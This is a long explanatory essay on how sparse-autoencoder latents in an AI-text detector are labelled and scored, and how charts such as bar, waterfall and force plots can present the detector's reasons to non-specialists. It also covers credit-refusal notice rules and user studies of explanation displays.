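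Dugan and colleagues' detector shows how latents get such labels. It reads the activity of Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google, at layers 7, 13, 17 and 22. Each of these layers has an SAE with 16,384 latents, so there are 65,536 latents to name. The detector has three versions. The "standard" version uses Google's published SAEs unchanged. For the "adapted-SAE" version, Dugan and colleagues trained those SAEs further on texts from the detection task but did not change the network. The "adapted-network" version uses SAEs trained on a network already fine-tuned to detect AI text. They trained the general-purpose detectors on about 611,000 texts by people and 39 language models, and a separate set of detectors on peer reviews of machine-learning papers.

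To label a latent, the pipeline first finds the latent's highest activation in each training text. It sorts the texts by that value and divides them into levels, with an extra level for texts in which the latent does not activate. It then draws ten texts from across the levels, so that the sample includes weak activations as well as strong ones. From each text it keeps the token where the latent is most active and about 20 tokens on either side, and it highlights every token whose activation exceeds 10% of the latent's highest activation in any text.

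Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost Google model, receives these snippets in groups, ordered from those that activate the latent most strongly to those that don't activate it, and writes a label of at most 20 words. It also writes up to three keywords and a three-sentence description, which appear in the detector's interface, but only the label is used in the next step.

In one published prompt given to the model, the highlighted token in the latent's strongest snippets is a slash in the web address of a preprint server, and the resulting label is "arxiv url path indicators". The weakest active snippets contain links to other publishers' sites, which the label doesn't cover.

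In the second pass, the same model checks the label by using it to predict the latent's activation level in each of 50 snippets. These snippets also have highlights, and if the latent doesn't activate in a snippet, the pipeline highlights a random token. The model therefore predicts from how well the highlighted words fit the label, which is easier than finding the right words in unmarked text.

EleutherAI calls this kind of test fuzzing. The original 2023 method gave the model a label and an unmarked text, and asked it to predict the activation on every token. That is closer to how a reader uses a label, but by EleutherAI's count it needed about 24,000 prompt tokens for five examples, compared with fewer than 800 for fuzzing.

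### What the simulation score measures

The simulation score of a latent is the Spearman rank correlation between the true levels of the 50 snippets and the predicted ones:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)(\hat r_i - \bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat r_i - \bar r)^2}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rank of snippet $i$ by its true level, $\hat r_i$ is its rank by predicted level, and $\bar r$ is the average rank, which is 25.5 for 50 snippets. Snippets with the same level each get the average of their ranks. A score of 1 means the predicted order matches the true order, 0 means the two orders are uncorrelated, and −1 means the predicted order is backwards.

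Dugan and colleagues keep only latents with a score of at least 0.7. An imperfect label can reach that threshold. Suppose the 50 snippets are divided evenly among the five levels in the published prompt, from 0 (silent) to 4 (strongest). A label scores 0.707 if it lets the model separate silent snippets from active ones perfectly but doesn't show how strong the active ones are. A label also scores 0.707 if it fits only the strongest level and the model treats levels 1 to 3 as silent. A label that fits levels 2 to 4 but misses level 1 scores 0.866, which is higher than the first label, which caught every activation.

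So a latent can pass the filter even if its label misses most of the places where it is active. The published scores suggest that many labels may work in this all-or-nothing way. Of 124 latents that passed the filter and were used in one of Dugan and colleagues' experiments, 44 scored between 0.700 and 0.707, and four of the twelve leading latents they list for peer reviews scored 0.866. This could be a coincidence, but such repeated scores would be expected if the model often sorted the snippets into two piles.

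The model might also score well without much help from the label, because it sees a batch of highlighted snippets together. If most of them highlight a slash and a few highlight some random word, it could guess that the latent is inactive in those few. Feldhus and Kopf note more generally that a high score may reflect the predicting model's pattern-matching. A useful control is to repeat the test with a random label, as EleutherAI did for its own scores, and see how far the score falls.

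For these reasons, a score of 0.87 does not mean that a label is "87% right", and scores from different tests aren't comparable. In the 2023 project, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons reached 0.8, but they were scored on the harder test with unmarked text. Scores are still useful for ranking latents within one detector. In Dugan and colleagues' paraphrase tests, the labels of higher-scoring latents were better guides to editing a text.

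### The price of readable latents

Dugan and colleagues apply the filter before they train the classifier, so every latent that contributes to the verdict has a label that passed. If they filtered only the display, the verdict would still depend partly on latents that nobody can read. An earlier method dropped a fixed number of the worst latents, which, as Dugan and colleagues point out, doesn't guarantee that the rest are readable.

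A classifier with fewer latents to choose from may be less accurate. The table gives the percentage of AI texts that each version caught, without and with the filter, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts. The first column of results is for texts like those in training, and the other three are for less familiar collections.

| Version | Familiar texts | COLING devtest | COLING test | RAID |
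|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.0 → 75.5 | 90.4 → 80.5 | 81.8 → 61.3 | 86.4 → 78.6 |
| Adapted SAE | 86.8 → 81.4 | 91.2 → 92.3 | 89.1 → 89.2 | 85.5 → 84.4 |
| Adapted network | 98.1 → 96.7 | 63.5 → 67.9 | 47.8 → 49.1 | 61.5 → 64.5 |

Dugan and colleagues conclude that the filter does not substantially reduce performance on unfamiliar texts, which is true of the two adapted versions but not of the standard one. The adapted-SAE detector loses about five points on familiar texts and almost nothing elsewhere. The adapted-network detector gains a little on unfamiliar texts, perhaps because the filter removes some latents that were useful only for the training data. The standard version loses between 8 and 20 points, and its F1 score on the COLING test set also falls, from 88.9 to 80.9.

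This is probably because the published SAEs have fewer latents with good labels for this material. In the peer-review detectors, 34% of the standard version's latents with a positive score (22,332 of 65,153) reach 0.7, compared with 60% for the adapted-SAE version. An operator who wants readable latents with little loss in F1 score therefore has to train the SAEs on the kind of text the detector will classify, which takes more work than downloading published ones. The filter barely lowers the peer-review detectors' F1 scores on reviews by the AI model whose writing they were trained on, and every version scores above 99 with or without it. On reviews by other models, the filter can lower scores more. For example, the standard version trained on Llama's reviews falls from 98.2 to 96.4 on reviews by GPT-4o.

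The threshold is also a choice. Dugan and colleagues use 0.85 for their example explanations, which leaves only about 9% of the standard version's latents in the peer-review detector. Their interface lets users change the threshold.

### Why labels tend to be too broad

A label can be too broad or too narrow. It has high precision if the latent is active in most of the places the label covers, and high recall if the label covers most of the places where the latent is active. In EleutherAI's example, a latent responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has perfect recall but poor precision, while "stop after don't" has perfect precision but misses the cases with "won't".

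Labels are usually too broad rather than too narrow, and Dugan and colleagues explain why with an example. Suppose a latent is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the dataset happens to follow "Hello", nothing in the data shows that "Hello" is required, and the model that writes the label will probably write something like "the word Tom". The snippets used to score the label in the second pass come from the same dataset, so the label still gets a perfect score.

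The problem can also occur with less extreme datasets. The pipeline picks texts that don't activate the latent at random, and few of them will contain a near miss, such as "Tom" without "Hello". Without near misses, a broad label scores as well as an exact one. The model's instructions may also contribute, since they call for a specific label, but not one so specific that it excludes most of the examples.

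To gauge the size of the problem, Dugan and colleagues asked language models to turn the labels of some latents into regular expressions, which are exact search patterns. They then compared the words each pattern matched with the words on which the latent was active. About half of the labels were nearly perfect, with an F1 score of at least 99.5, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. They call this check informal, and it only works for labels that can be translated into a search pattern, such as "the word thorough" but not "academic phrases predicting future influence". Vaguer labels like the second are unlikely to be more precise than the ones tested.

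An over-broad label misleads readers about what the detector responds to. Suppose a latent responds to "thorough" only in certain stock phrases, but its label is "the word thorough." A student who sees that label will conclude that the detector flags the word, and may object that half the class used it, which doesn't address what the detector does. Some latents have the opposite problem and don't activate where their concept is plainly present.

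Several methods deliberately look for near misses. EleutherAI suggests drawing them from texts that activate similar latents, though its early version of this didn't properly account for latents that are active together. It also had a language model write ten new texts to fit a label, then checked whether the latent was active on them. For a significant fraction of labels it wasn't, either because the label left out necessary context or because the model wrote poor examples. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) use an AI agent that proposes several labels for a latent, designs experiments to test them and revises them based on the results. They report labels that are significantly better both at predicting activations and at producing texts that trigger the latent.

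### What a list of labels looks like to a reader

An unfiltered list of latents can be baffling. One amateur probe, trained to tell sentences about AI and computers from sentences about people and older tools, gives non-zero weights to 82 of about 16,000 latents. The largest weight, +0.047, is on a latent labelled "references to innovation and technology development", which makes sense. The fifth-ranked latent is for names or terms related to "Blas" and "laser", and the eighth is for fortune cookies and the superstitions around them. Both count against AI. The latent for artificial intelligence ranks twelfth.

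The person who built the probe couldn't say whether the fortune-cookie entry was a fluke in the probe or a mistake in the label, and someone who sees only the list has even less to go on. A fluke is quite possible, because the dataset had only 64 pairs of sentences and the probe could choose from 2,000 preselected latents. With so many candidates, some will separate 128 sentences by luck. Given the other reported figures, the 88.5% accuracy on held-out data matches 23 correct answers out of 26, so one more mistake would have lowered it by almost four points.

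Other entries make sense individually but not together. For example, "technical terms related to programming or server operations" counts towards AI, while "terms related to technical processes and methodologies" counts against it. The two latents presumably respond to different things, but their labels don't show the difference.

A quality filter reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Dugan and colleagues' general-purpose detector uses two latents with the identical label "newline characters in scientific or technical text", and two more with nearly the same wording. All four score above 0.85 and are among the detector's strongest signs of human writing. A reader would reasonably take them for one reason repeated four times. They may be near-duplicates, in which case a display could add them up, or they may respond to line breaks in different settings that the labels don't distinguish.

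The reverse also happens, when latents with nothing obvious in common get similar labels. Two of the detector's signs of AI writing have labels about repeated phrases or words. The keywords for the first include "long story" and "of a Hamiltonian", and those for the second include "combo" and "Materialism". The score does not measure this overlap, because the pipeline tests each label only against its own latent. Testing each label against the activations of other latents would show how many of them it fits.

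Some labels are specific but still seem to misdescribe what the latent detects. The third-strongest sign of AI writing in the same detector is labelled "critical commentary or argumentative analysis of student policies and social responsibility". A student who wrote about school rules would think the topic itself was suspicious. But the keywords include "have", "effects" and "unfair", so the latent may well respond to a style of argument common in AI-written student essays. Its score is 0.892, one of the highest in the list.

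The medical text by Llama 3 in which one latent supplied 2.10 of the 3.10 towards AI is a good example of why to show more than the label. That latent's label describes filler text "commonly used by ai language models when declining personal questions". The words highlighted for it include "Please note that", in an answer about a newborn's blood test. A reader can see that this is a stock caution and might be the same kind of phrase as "As an AI language model". With only the label, the reader would search the answer for a refused personal question. Another latent in that explanation has a label about gore and bloodcurdling screams, but is active around the words "blood transfusions".

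So a person contesting a verdict will probably find the highlighted words from their own text more useful than the label, which works best as a hint about what those words have in common.

### Names for what a latent causes

Every label so far describes what activates a latent, but some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. For example, EleutherAI found a latent in a language model that is active on various prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The model used to label it did not identify a pattern in those inputs, but when the latent is active, the language model becomes more likely to continue with "she", "her" or "herself".

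There is a quick way to look for such effects. It uses the latent's column in the decoder, $d_j$, and the network's own table $W_U$, which turns its final activity into a score for every possible next token. The product

$$W_U\, d_j$$

estimates how much the latent raises or lowers each of those scores, although it ignores everything that later layers do in between. The tokens with the highest values show what the latent promotes.

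A latent's contribution to a classifier built on latents depends only on when the latent is active, so its label should describe that, even if the accurate description is "various function words and punctuation". A label like "promotes female pronouns" is useful to someone studying how the network generates text, but a reader of the classifier's display would look for female pronouns in the text and find that the latent had been active on a comma. Dugan and colleagues' pipeline is given only snippets, so its labels describe when a latent is active. For an existing neural classifier, it may be better to label a latent by its effect on the output. Feldhus and Kopf accordingly separate tests of labels into those that look at the inputs that activate a unit and those that intervene on the unit and observe the output.

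A display should show which kind of label it uses. EleutherAI notes that the two kinds of latent are not clearly separated, and that a latent with an obvious trigger may have important effects that its label leaves out.

### Testing a latent without a label

When a label fails, the latent may be meaningless, or it may have a clear meaning that the labelling model missed or that doesn't fit into 20 words. Paulo and Belrose propose distinguishing these cases without using a label. In their view, a latent is interpretable if a person can tell examples that activate it from examples that don't, even if no one can put the difference into words.

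The test shows five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the latent, and the fifth is an intruder that activates only other latents. In the four passages, the tokens that activate the latent are highlighted. In the intruder, a similar number of tokens are highlighted at random. The task is to pick the intruder, and a random guess is right 20% of the time.

People picked the intruder 64% of the time on 105 latents from a small language model, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on about one in seven. So people could see a pattern in most latents without a label, but couldn't find one in a minority.

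However, the people were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who know what latents tend to look like. The result shows that experienced people can see the patterns, but someone on a misconduct panel might do worse. The two agreed well, with a correlation of 0.87 on a subset of 40 latents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, and the model mostly did worse than the people. This suggests that language models don't pass the test by using patterns that humans can't see, which makes them a plausible substitute for people when there are thousands of latents to check.

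In a variant of the test that is relevant to the simulation score, all five passages activate the latent, and the intruder differs only in how strongly it does so. Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, found the weakest passage among four of the strongest 51% of the time. When it had to find a strong passage among weak ones, it did no better than chance and sometimes clearly worse, at around 13%. If strength is this hard to see in the passages themselves, we can't expect even a very good label to convey it, and readers may be unable to interpret a display's fine shades of activation strength.

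Chiaburu and colleagues ran a small test with a wider group of people, using two latents from a vision network that had processed photographs of birds. Participants first saw five photographs for each latent, with each of 16 patches scored low, medium or high, and described in their own words what the latent responded to. They then predicted the patch scores for ten new photographs, half of which activated the latent strongly and half of which were random. Participants took 25 minutes on average to complete the test for both latents.

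Most of them worked out that the first latent responded to branches and the second to water, but predicting the scores was harder. Their predictions correlated with the true scores at an average of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and people varied a great deal, especially on water. A language model given only captions of the patches did better, at 0.66 and 0.88. The human and model results correlated at 0.62 across 14 of the photographs, but with so few photographs the true value could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

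These were also favourable conditions. Both latents were among the most active in the SAE, and each has a familiar one-word name. Of the 21 people who took part, only 16 counted, because Chiaburu and colleagues removed those who gave no description, or a very vague one, for both latents. They cite "I don't know" as one such answer. Removing these people is defensible in a study of whether automatic scores agree with human judgement, but an estimate of how many people can read a latent from pictures needs to include them.

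## Which charts can show the top latents, and what does each one hide?

The invented peer review's score of 1.5, or 82%, is the sum of six numbers: the starting value of −0.4, the contributions of the four named latents, and the remainder. Every chart described here uses those six numbers and leaves out some information. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, compared 26 displays from 20 explanation tools and found 27 yes-or-no properties on which they differ, such as whether colour shows the direction of a feature's effect and whether a printed number shows its size. These tools explain decisions about tabular data, such as loan applications, but a designer can put a latent where the applicant's age or income would go.

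### Bars, strips and tables

The plainest form is the two-sided bar chart. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations with people who have no technical training, give the bar chart as the typical choice for showing what several features contributed. The review looks like this:

```
                       towards human | towards AI
Asks for clarification               |████████████  +1.2
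Sentence opening with "I"   █████████|              −0.9
The word "thorough"                  |████████      +0.8
Bold heading with colon              |██████        +0.6
All other latents                    |██            +0.2
```

Each bar's length shows the size of a contribution, and the side of the line it falls on shows the direction. All the bars start from the same line, so they are easy to compare. The chart doesn't show how the bars turn into a probability of 82%. It also doesn't show that the score started at −0.4, so someone who adds up the bars gets 1.9 instead of the final score of 1.5. LIME, a widely used explanation tool, puts a small chart of the predicted probabilities next to its bars, which helps viewers relate the bars to the probability but doesn't show the starting score.

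A waterfall chart includes the starting value. Each bar begins where the previous one ended, so its horizontal position shows the running total. Length still shows the size of the contribution, and colour shows its direction. With the largest bars first, the review's total starts at −0.4 and moves to 0.8, −0.1, 0.7, 1.3 and then 1.5.

The classifier adds everything up at once, but that running total makes the process look like a sequence of events. A viewer would probably conclude, wrongly, that the "I" sentence brought the review back to the human side of zero and that "thorough" then pushed it across. If the designer puts the smallest bars first, the total goes from −0.4 to −0.2, 0.4, 1.2, 0.3 and 1.5, and the bold heading seems to push it across instead.

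Converting each running total into a probability makes this worse, because the clarification latent then adds 29 percentage points when it comes first and 24 when it comes last.

Waterfalls often start at the average prediction and end at the prediction for the case in question, which is how Lin and Fukuyama describe the chart. Drawn this way, the review's waterfall would start at −0.29 and have no bar for the "I" latent. In Lin and Fukuyama's example, a model predicts that someone earns less than $50,000 a year, and by far the longest bar is for capital gains, which the person didn't have. The equivalent bar for an essay would be for a phrase that the student didn't write.

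A force plot lays all the contributions end to end in one strip. In the version that Kaufman and colleagues tested, red sections on the left push the score up, blue sections on the right push it down, and the two colours meet at the final score, with the largest sections nearest that point. For the review, the red part runs from −1.3 to 1.5 and the blue part from 1.5 to 2.4. The right end, 2.4, is the score without the evidence for a human author, and the left end, −1.3, is the score without the evidence for AI, though few viewers would guess this.

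The force plot makes it very easy to compare the totals on each side (2.8 towards AI, 0.9 towards human), but it shows small contributions poorly. The remainder takes up about 5% of the strip, which is too little for a label, and a verdict that depends on 30 small latents would appear as a row of unlabelled slivers.

ELI5, a Python package, prints a coloured table instead. Clarification is at the top in deep green, "thorough" and the heading follow in paler greens, and the "I" latent is at the bottom in red. A row's position shows direction and rank, its shade shows size, and a printed number gives the exact value. The numbers are the table's main advantage, since readers can't tell from two shades of green that one contribution is 1.5 times the other. The table's weakness is its order. In a table of 40 rows, the strongest evidence for a human author sits below dozens of trivial entries,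 and a designer who keeps only the top rows removes it.

The colours are not standard either. A contribution that raises the score is red in a force plot, orange in LIME and green in ELI5. In a detector, a higher score points towards AI, so ELI5 would show evidence against a student in green. It would be safer to use two colours that don't suggest good and bad, and to print the direction in words as well.

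### Highlights, cards, sliders and sentences

Highlighting shows the explanation in the text itself, with stronger colour for more important words, so an accused student can go straight to the sentences in question. However, Dugan and colleagues object that explanations that only score words don't show why those words count. A highlighted "I" might count because it is a pronoun, because it opens a sentence, or because of the verb after it.

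Highlighting can also mislead viewers about which words mattered. Suppose "thorough" appears three times in the review, with activations of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4. A display that colours words by activation would mark all three, and the viewer would assume that each added to the score. But with maximum pooling, only the highest activation counts, so the first "thorough" sets the latent's value and, with a weight of 0.8, the latent contributes +0.8. If the reviewer deletes that word and the other activations stay the same, the 0.9 activation sets the value instead, and the contribution falls only to +0.72. The display therefore needs to mark the deciding word differently from the rest, or explain that repeats don't add up.

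A card for each latent combines its label, its contribution, the words from the reader's text and a few examples from other texts. Cards show more of the reason for a classification than any other chart here, but they also take up the most room. Five cards may fill a screen, which makes it hard to see the total or compare the latents unless each card also has a small bar on a shared scale.

The examples on a card can mislead even when they are genuine. Kerrigan and colleagues show a latent whose strongest activations are all about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones are about international conflict in general. Another latent activates most strongly on text about the Space Shuttle, but its weaker activations include a person "shuttled" from place to place. If the latent is only weakly active in the reader's text, the strongest examples illustrate something else. The card should instead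 show texts where the latent is similarly active.

Sliders let the viewer change a latent and see how the score changes. For example, dragging the clarification latent from 2.4 to 4.0 raises the probability from 82% to 91%. A related chart, the ceteris-paribus profile, has a small graph for each feature that plots the model's output against the feature's whole range of values and marks the current value. For a linear classifier on a log-odds scale, each graph is a straight line whose slope is the latent's weight.

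The viewer can't directly see how much each latent contributed to this verdict. Kaufman and colleagues note that people have to infer a feature's influence from how much its graph swings. But a latent with a large weight has a steep line even if it is inactive in the text and contributed nothing. A slider also suggests that a writer can change one latent alone, when rewriting a sentence to lower one will usually change others too. Jin and colleagues found that examples of what would have changed the result can confuse people, and they suggest showing only features that the person can control.

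The last form is a written sentence: "The detector gave this review an 82% chance of being AI-written, mainly because it asks for clarification, uses the word 'thorough' and has a bold heading with a colon, although a sentence opening with 'I' counted the other way." Only the order of the phrases shows which mattered more. A sentence works in a letter, over the phone and with a screen reader, but it hides the size of each feature's contribution and gives only the total. The word "because" is true of the detector's score, but a reader may take it as a claim about how the review came to be written. Jin and colleagues list this illusion of causality as a drawback of feature contributions in general and advise designers to warn people about it.

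The tool Anchors produces a rule instead, such as "if a review asks for clarification and uses 'thorough', the detector nearly always flags it". It also reports the rule's precision, which is how often the model gives the same result when the rule's conditions hold. A rule is easy to repeat and to check against other texts, but it leaves out how much each feature contributed and any evidence against the result.

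For someone contesting a verdict, the best combination seems to be a two-sided bar chart, with the starting value and total printed on it, linked to the highlighted text. The bars show how much each latent mattered, and the highlights show where in the text it did.

### What the specialists' tools offer

SAE researchers already have their own displays. The Python library sae_vis reproduces the dashboards that Anthropic published for its SAEs. *SAE Visualizer* (McDougall, 2024) describes the library's two views. The feature-centric view starts from one latent and includes the passages in a large dataset where it is most active. The prompt-centric view starts from a text the user supplies and lists the latents that score highest on it. According to *SAE-VIS*, the library's announcement post, a menu lets the user choose which token to examine and which metric to rank by. McDougall no longer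 actively maintains the library, but SAELens, a larger toolkit, uses its own version of the code.

The website Neuronpedia shows passages at several levels of activation, and a label written by GPT-4o-mini, for every latent in Google's published SAEs for Gemma 2 (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025, *ConceptViz*). The passages come from 36,864 segments of general text, each 128 tokens long. Visitors can also test their own text. Dugan and colleagues' standard detector uses SAEs from the same collection, so its builder could in principle use these labels, though a label based on general text may not fit what the latent does in peer reviews. Li and colleagues built their own tool partly because checking labels against hundreds of passages by hand is slow.

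Neither tool shows how a latent relates to a classifier's decisions, and Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer to fill that gap. It has three tabs:

- Overview gives the size of the dataset and the SAE, the classifier's error rate, a table of predicted against true classes (a confusion matrix), and a histogram of how often latents are active.
- Feature Detail covers a single latent. It shows snippets with a coloured line under each active token, a box for testing new text, a confusion matrix for the texts that activate the latent, and a heatmap of the average predicted probability of each class at each level of activation.
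- Feature Table has one row per latent, with its error rate, how often it is active, small versions of the charts and its top example. The user ranks and filters latents here.

A misconduct panel assessing one essay would have little need for the histograms, confusion matrices, latent numbers and choice of ranking metrics, which help someone explore a model. Even the doctoral students in SAEfarer's pilot didn't always find it clear how to rank latents by error rate, though they had first had a presentation, a tutorial and a practice session.

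The prompt-centric view in sae_vis is the closest to what the panel needs, because it starts from a text. To make it explain a verdict, a builder would have to rank latents by their contribution to the detector's score, combine tokens the way the detector does, and show the starting value, the total and the remainder. The view would also have to show the whole text. SAEfarer's users often asked for this because a snippet could leave out the context that made a latent active. For the same reason, the activations sometimes changed when someone copied a snippet into the test box. A student who tests one highlighted sentence on its own could easily get a different result and conclude that the display is wrong.

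### How many latents to show, and what to do with the rest

A fixed number of bars doesn't suit every text. In Dugan and colleagues' medical text by Llama 3, one bar would cover two-thirds of the evidence towards AI, while in their GPT-4o review, seven bars would cover only about 60%. One alternative is to fix the coverage instead:

$$C_k = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} |c_j|}{\sum_{j} |c_j|}$$

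Here $c_j$ is the contribution of latent $j$, and the vertical bars drop its sign. The display uses the smallest $k$ for which $C_k$ reaches a chosen level, such as 80%.

Another option is to add bars until the hidden latents can't change the verdict. With a cut-off of 50%, the hidden contributions towards AI must add up to less than the score. In the GPT-4o review, they add up to 0.88 after seven bars and the score is about 1.5, so seven bars are enough. With a cut-off of 70%, seven are too few, because the score is only about 0.7 above the cut-off, which is less than 0.88. This rule suits a panel deciding whether to rely on the verdict, while the earlier rule suits someone who wants to know what the score consists of.

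Jin and colleagues suggest letting users set the threshold and open further details on demand. These are sensible extras, but many people will never change the default view, so it still has to be a fair summary.

The remainder should have its own bar. Without it, the review's waterfall would stop at 1.3, or 79%, and a careful viewer would notice the gap, but a two-sided bar chart would not look incomplete.

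A single bar for the remainder can still hide latents that cancel each other out. The review's +0.2 might come from one small latent, in which case the four named latents cover 95% of the total by the formula above. Or it might combine +1.2 from some latents with −1.0 from others, in which case the named latents cover 61%. Two remainder bars, one for each direction and each with a count of its latents, would show the difference. In the GPT-4o review, the bar for the hidden evidence towards AI would be more than three times as long as any named bar. That would be accurate, though it may look odd, because no single feature dominated that verdict.

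A list that leaves out the evidence against the verdict is shorter and more persuasive, but it makes the verdict look too certain. The starting value and the three latents pointing towards AI would alone give the review a score of 2.2, or 90%, which is higher than the detector's actual score. A panel that already suspects the student would see its suspicion confirmed, and Jin and colleagues list confirmation bias as another drawback of this kind of explanation.

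It is better to rank contributions by size, regardless of direction, and to include the largest one against the verdict even if it would otherwise be too small to make the chart. Showing equal numbers for and against is misleading, because three reasons on each side look balanced even when the totals are 2.8 and 0.9.

### Axes, near-duplicates and several classes

Charting software often stretches the axis so that the longest bar fills the space. The top bar in the GPT-4o review (0.27) would then be as long as the top bar in the Llama text (2.10), although its value is about an eighth as large. An instructor reading a stack of flagged essays would see one overwhelming reason in each. A fixed axis prevents this and makes essays comparable, but in a case like the GPT-4o review, all the bars would be short and hard to tell apart. Printing the numbers solves most of that problem. Short bars also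 show a panel at a glance that no single reason was strong. If a rare contribution is too large for the fixed axis, the designer can break the bar visibly and print its value.

Splitting a latent into near-duplicates can push it out of a top-$k$ list, so it makes sense to merge duplicates before choosing the top $k$. However, it is hard to decide which latents should count as one reason.

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that groups latents whose directions in the network's activity are close. One group contains three latents related to music albums, which a display could reasonably merge into one bar. Another contains latents for sugar, honey and bees, which are clearly related but would be strange to present as a single reason. Matching latents by their labels can also go wrong, as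 when the tool's search for "fox" kept returning latents about Fox News.

Two-dimensional maps of the same latents can also differ from each other. Yan and colleagues warn that UMAP, a common method for reducing thousands of dimensions to two, can separate latents that are neighbours in the original space and put unrelated ones together. Closeness on such a map is therefore not enough reason to merge latents.

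Merging can also hide contributions that cancel out. If one latent in a group adds 0.6 to the score and another subtracts 0.5, the merged bar shows +0.1, and two strong contributions look like a trivial one. A cautious builder would merge only latents that are active on the same words in many texts and push the score in the same direction, and would let the viewer open the merged bar to see its parts.

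When there are several classes, Lin and Fukuyama replace the waterfall with a path. The path has one dimension per class, and each feature adds a step, with the largest step first. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then reduces the path to two dimensions so it can be plotted. In their simulated data, the paths clearly showed two groups of cases reaching the same class by different routes. An auditor might find that useful, but a reader without training would struggle because the two axes are mixtures of classes and have no everyday names.

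For a news classifier, a simpler design is to let the reader choose a question, such as "Why Sports and not Business?", and draw an ordinary two-sided bar chart of the differences between those two classes. That chart doesn't show how close "World" came, so the probabilities of all the classes should appear next to it. Separate bar charts would show every class, but the viewer would have to do the subtraction.

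### Four reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have sent applicants something like a top-k display for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, points out that it isn't enough to say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Orion Newby's detector reports, which were percentages, would not have met that standard.

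The official interpretation, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors that the scoring system used. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with the interpretation's example, "age of automobile". By the same standard, an explanation of a detector that relied on full stops would have to list them as a reason.

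The CFPB also publishes a sample letter for credit scoring, which lists four reasons why the applicant did not score well "compared with other applicants": insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience and the number of recent inquiries on the credit report (*Appendix C to Part 1002*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile in August 2026).

The "other applicants" can be those who only just passed or all applicants. The CFPB accepts both comparisons, and they can produce different lists. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for bank references and 10 for occupation. Applicants who only just passed average 30 for bank references and 22 for occupation, so the applicant is 20 points short on the first and 12 on the second, and bank references come first. All applicants average 15 for bank references and 20 for occupation, so the shortfalls are 5 and 10, and occupation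 comes first. The applicant can't tell from the sample letter which comparison the lender used.

Unlike a bar chart, the letter shows no sizes, no factors in the applicant's favour and no remainder, so someone who fixes all four problems may still be refused for a fifth. It may also omit the direction of a factor's effect. According to the legislative history of the 1976 amendments to the Act, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient", for example because they had lived in the area for too short a time. Yet the official interpretation allows a lender to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A detector's list that gave only "sentence openings" would leave out the direction in the same way.

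In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB warned lenders that use AI or complex models not to rely on the sample forms' checklist for these notices if the listed reasons don't accurately and specifically describe why they refused the applicant. The agency has since withdrawn the circular, which is listed in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025). It withdrew an earlier circular on complex algorithms on May 12, 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The agency amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the three main changes described in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) don't concern the notices.

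The withdrawals matter less than they might seem to, because the regulation's appendix contains much the same rule. Ticking the closest reason on the form isn't enough to comply. A lender that considers only bank references has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The label about declining personal questions would be hard to defend under that rule, because its latent was active on "Please note that".

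## What do non-specialists understand from these displays?

People without technical training can usually read from a bar chart what a model decided, which features mattered most and which way they pushed the decision. They do much worse when a display doesn't show this directly and they have to work it out. How well people think they understood a display is a poor guide to whether they did, yet several studies measure only that. Most of the evidence is about everyday features such as age and working hours, and only part of it applies to latents.

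### Six displays of the same loan decisions

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* reports the largest experiment, with 818 participants from a crowdsourcing site. About three-quarters described themselves as beginners in machine learning or as knowing nothing about it. For the main comparison, 438 people each saw one of six displays, and the other 380 took part in follow-up experiments.

The model approved or refused loans based on age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. It was trained on census data and was badly biased. In a test set, it approved 24% of the men and 1.4% of the women. Participants worked through seven scenarios, one of which paired a man and a woman who differed only in sex and got different decisions. They said whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power and which factors pushed towards yes or no. The comprehension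 score is the number of correct answers. Kaufman and colleagues gave every display the same contributions in the same order of importance, so that only the design differed.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (two-sided bars) | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
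| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors rules | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

These scores are counts, not percentages, but the scores on individual parts give some idea of how well users did. LIME users averaged 7.73 on whether the model would approve the loan, presumably out of eight, since the scenarios contained eight applicants. They found it harder to name the strongest feature, averaging 5.70.

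The four displays that state the size and direction of each feature's contribution averaged 39.0, while the two that leave people to infer them averaged 23.5. The top four are within five points of each other. So for a designer, choosing between bars and a waterfall probably matters much less than stating the contributions at all.

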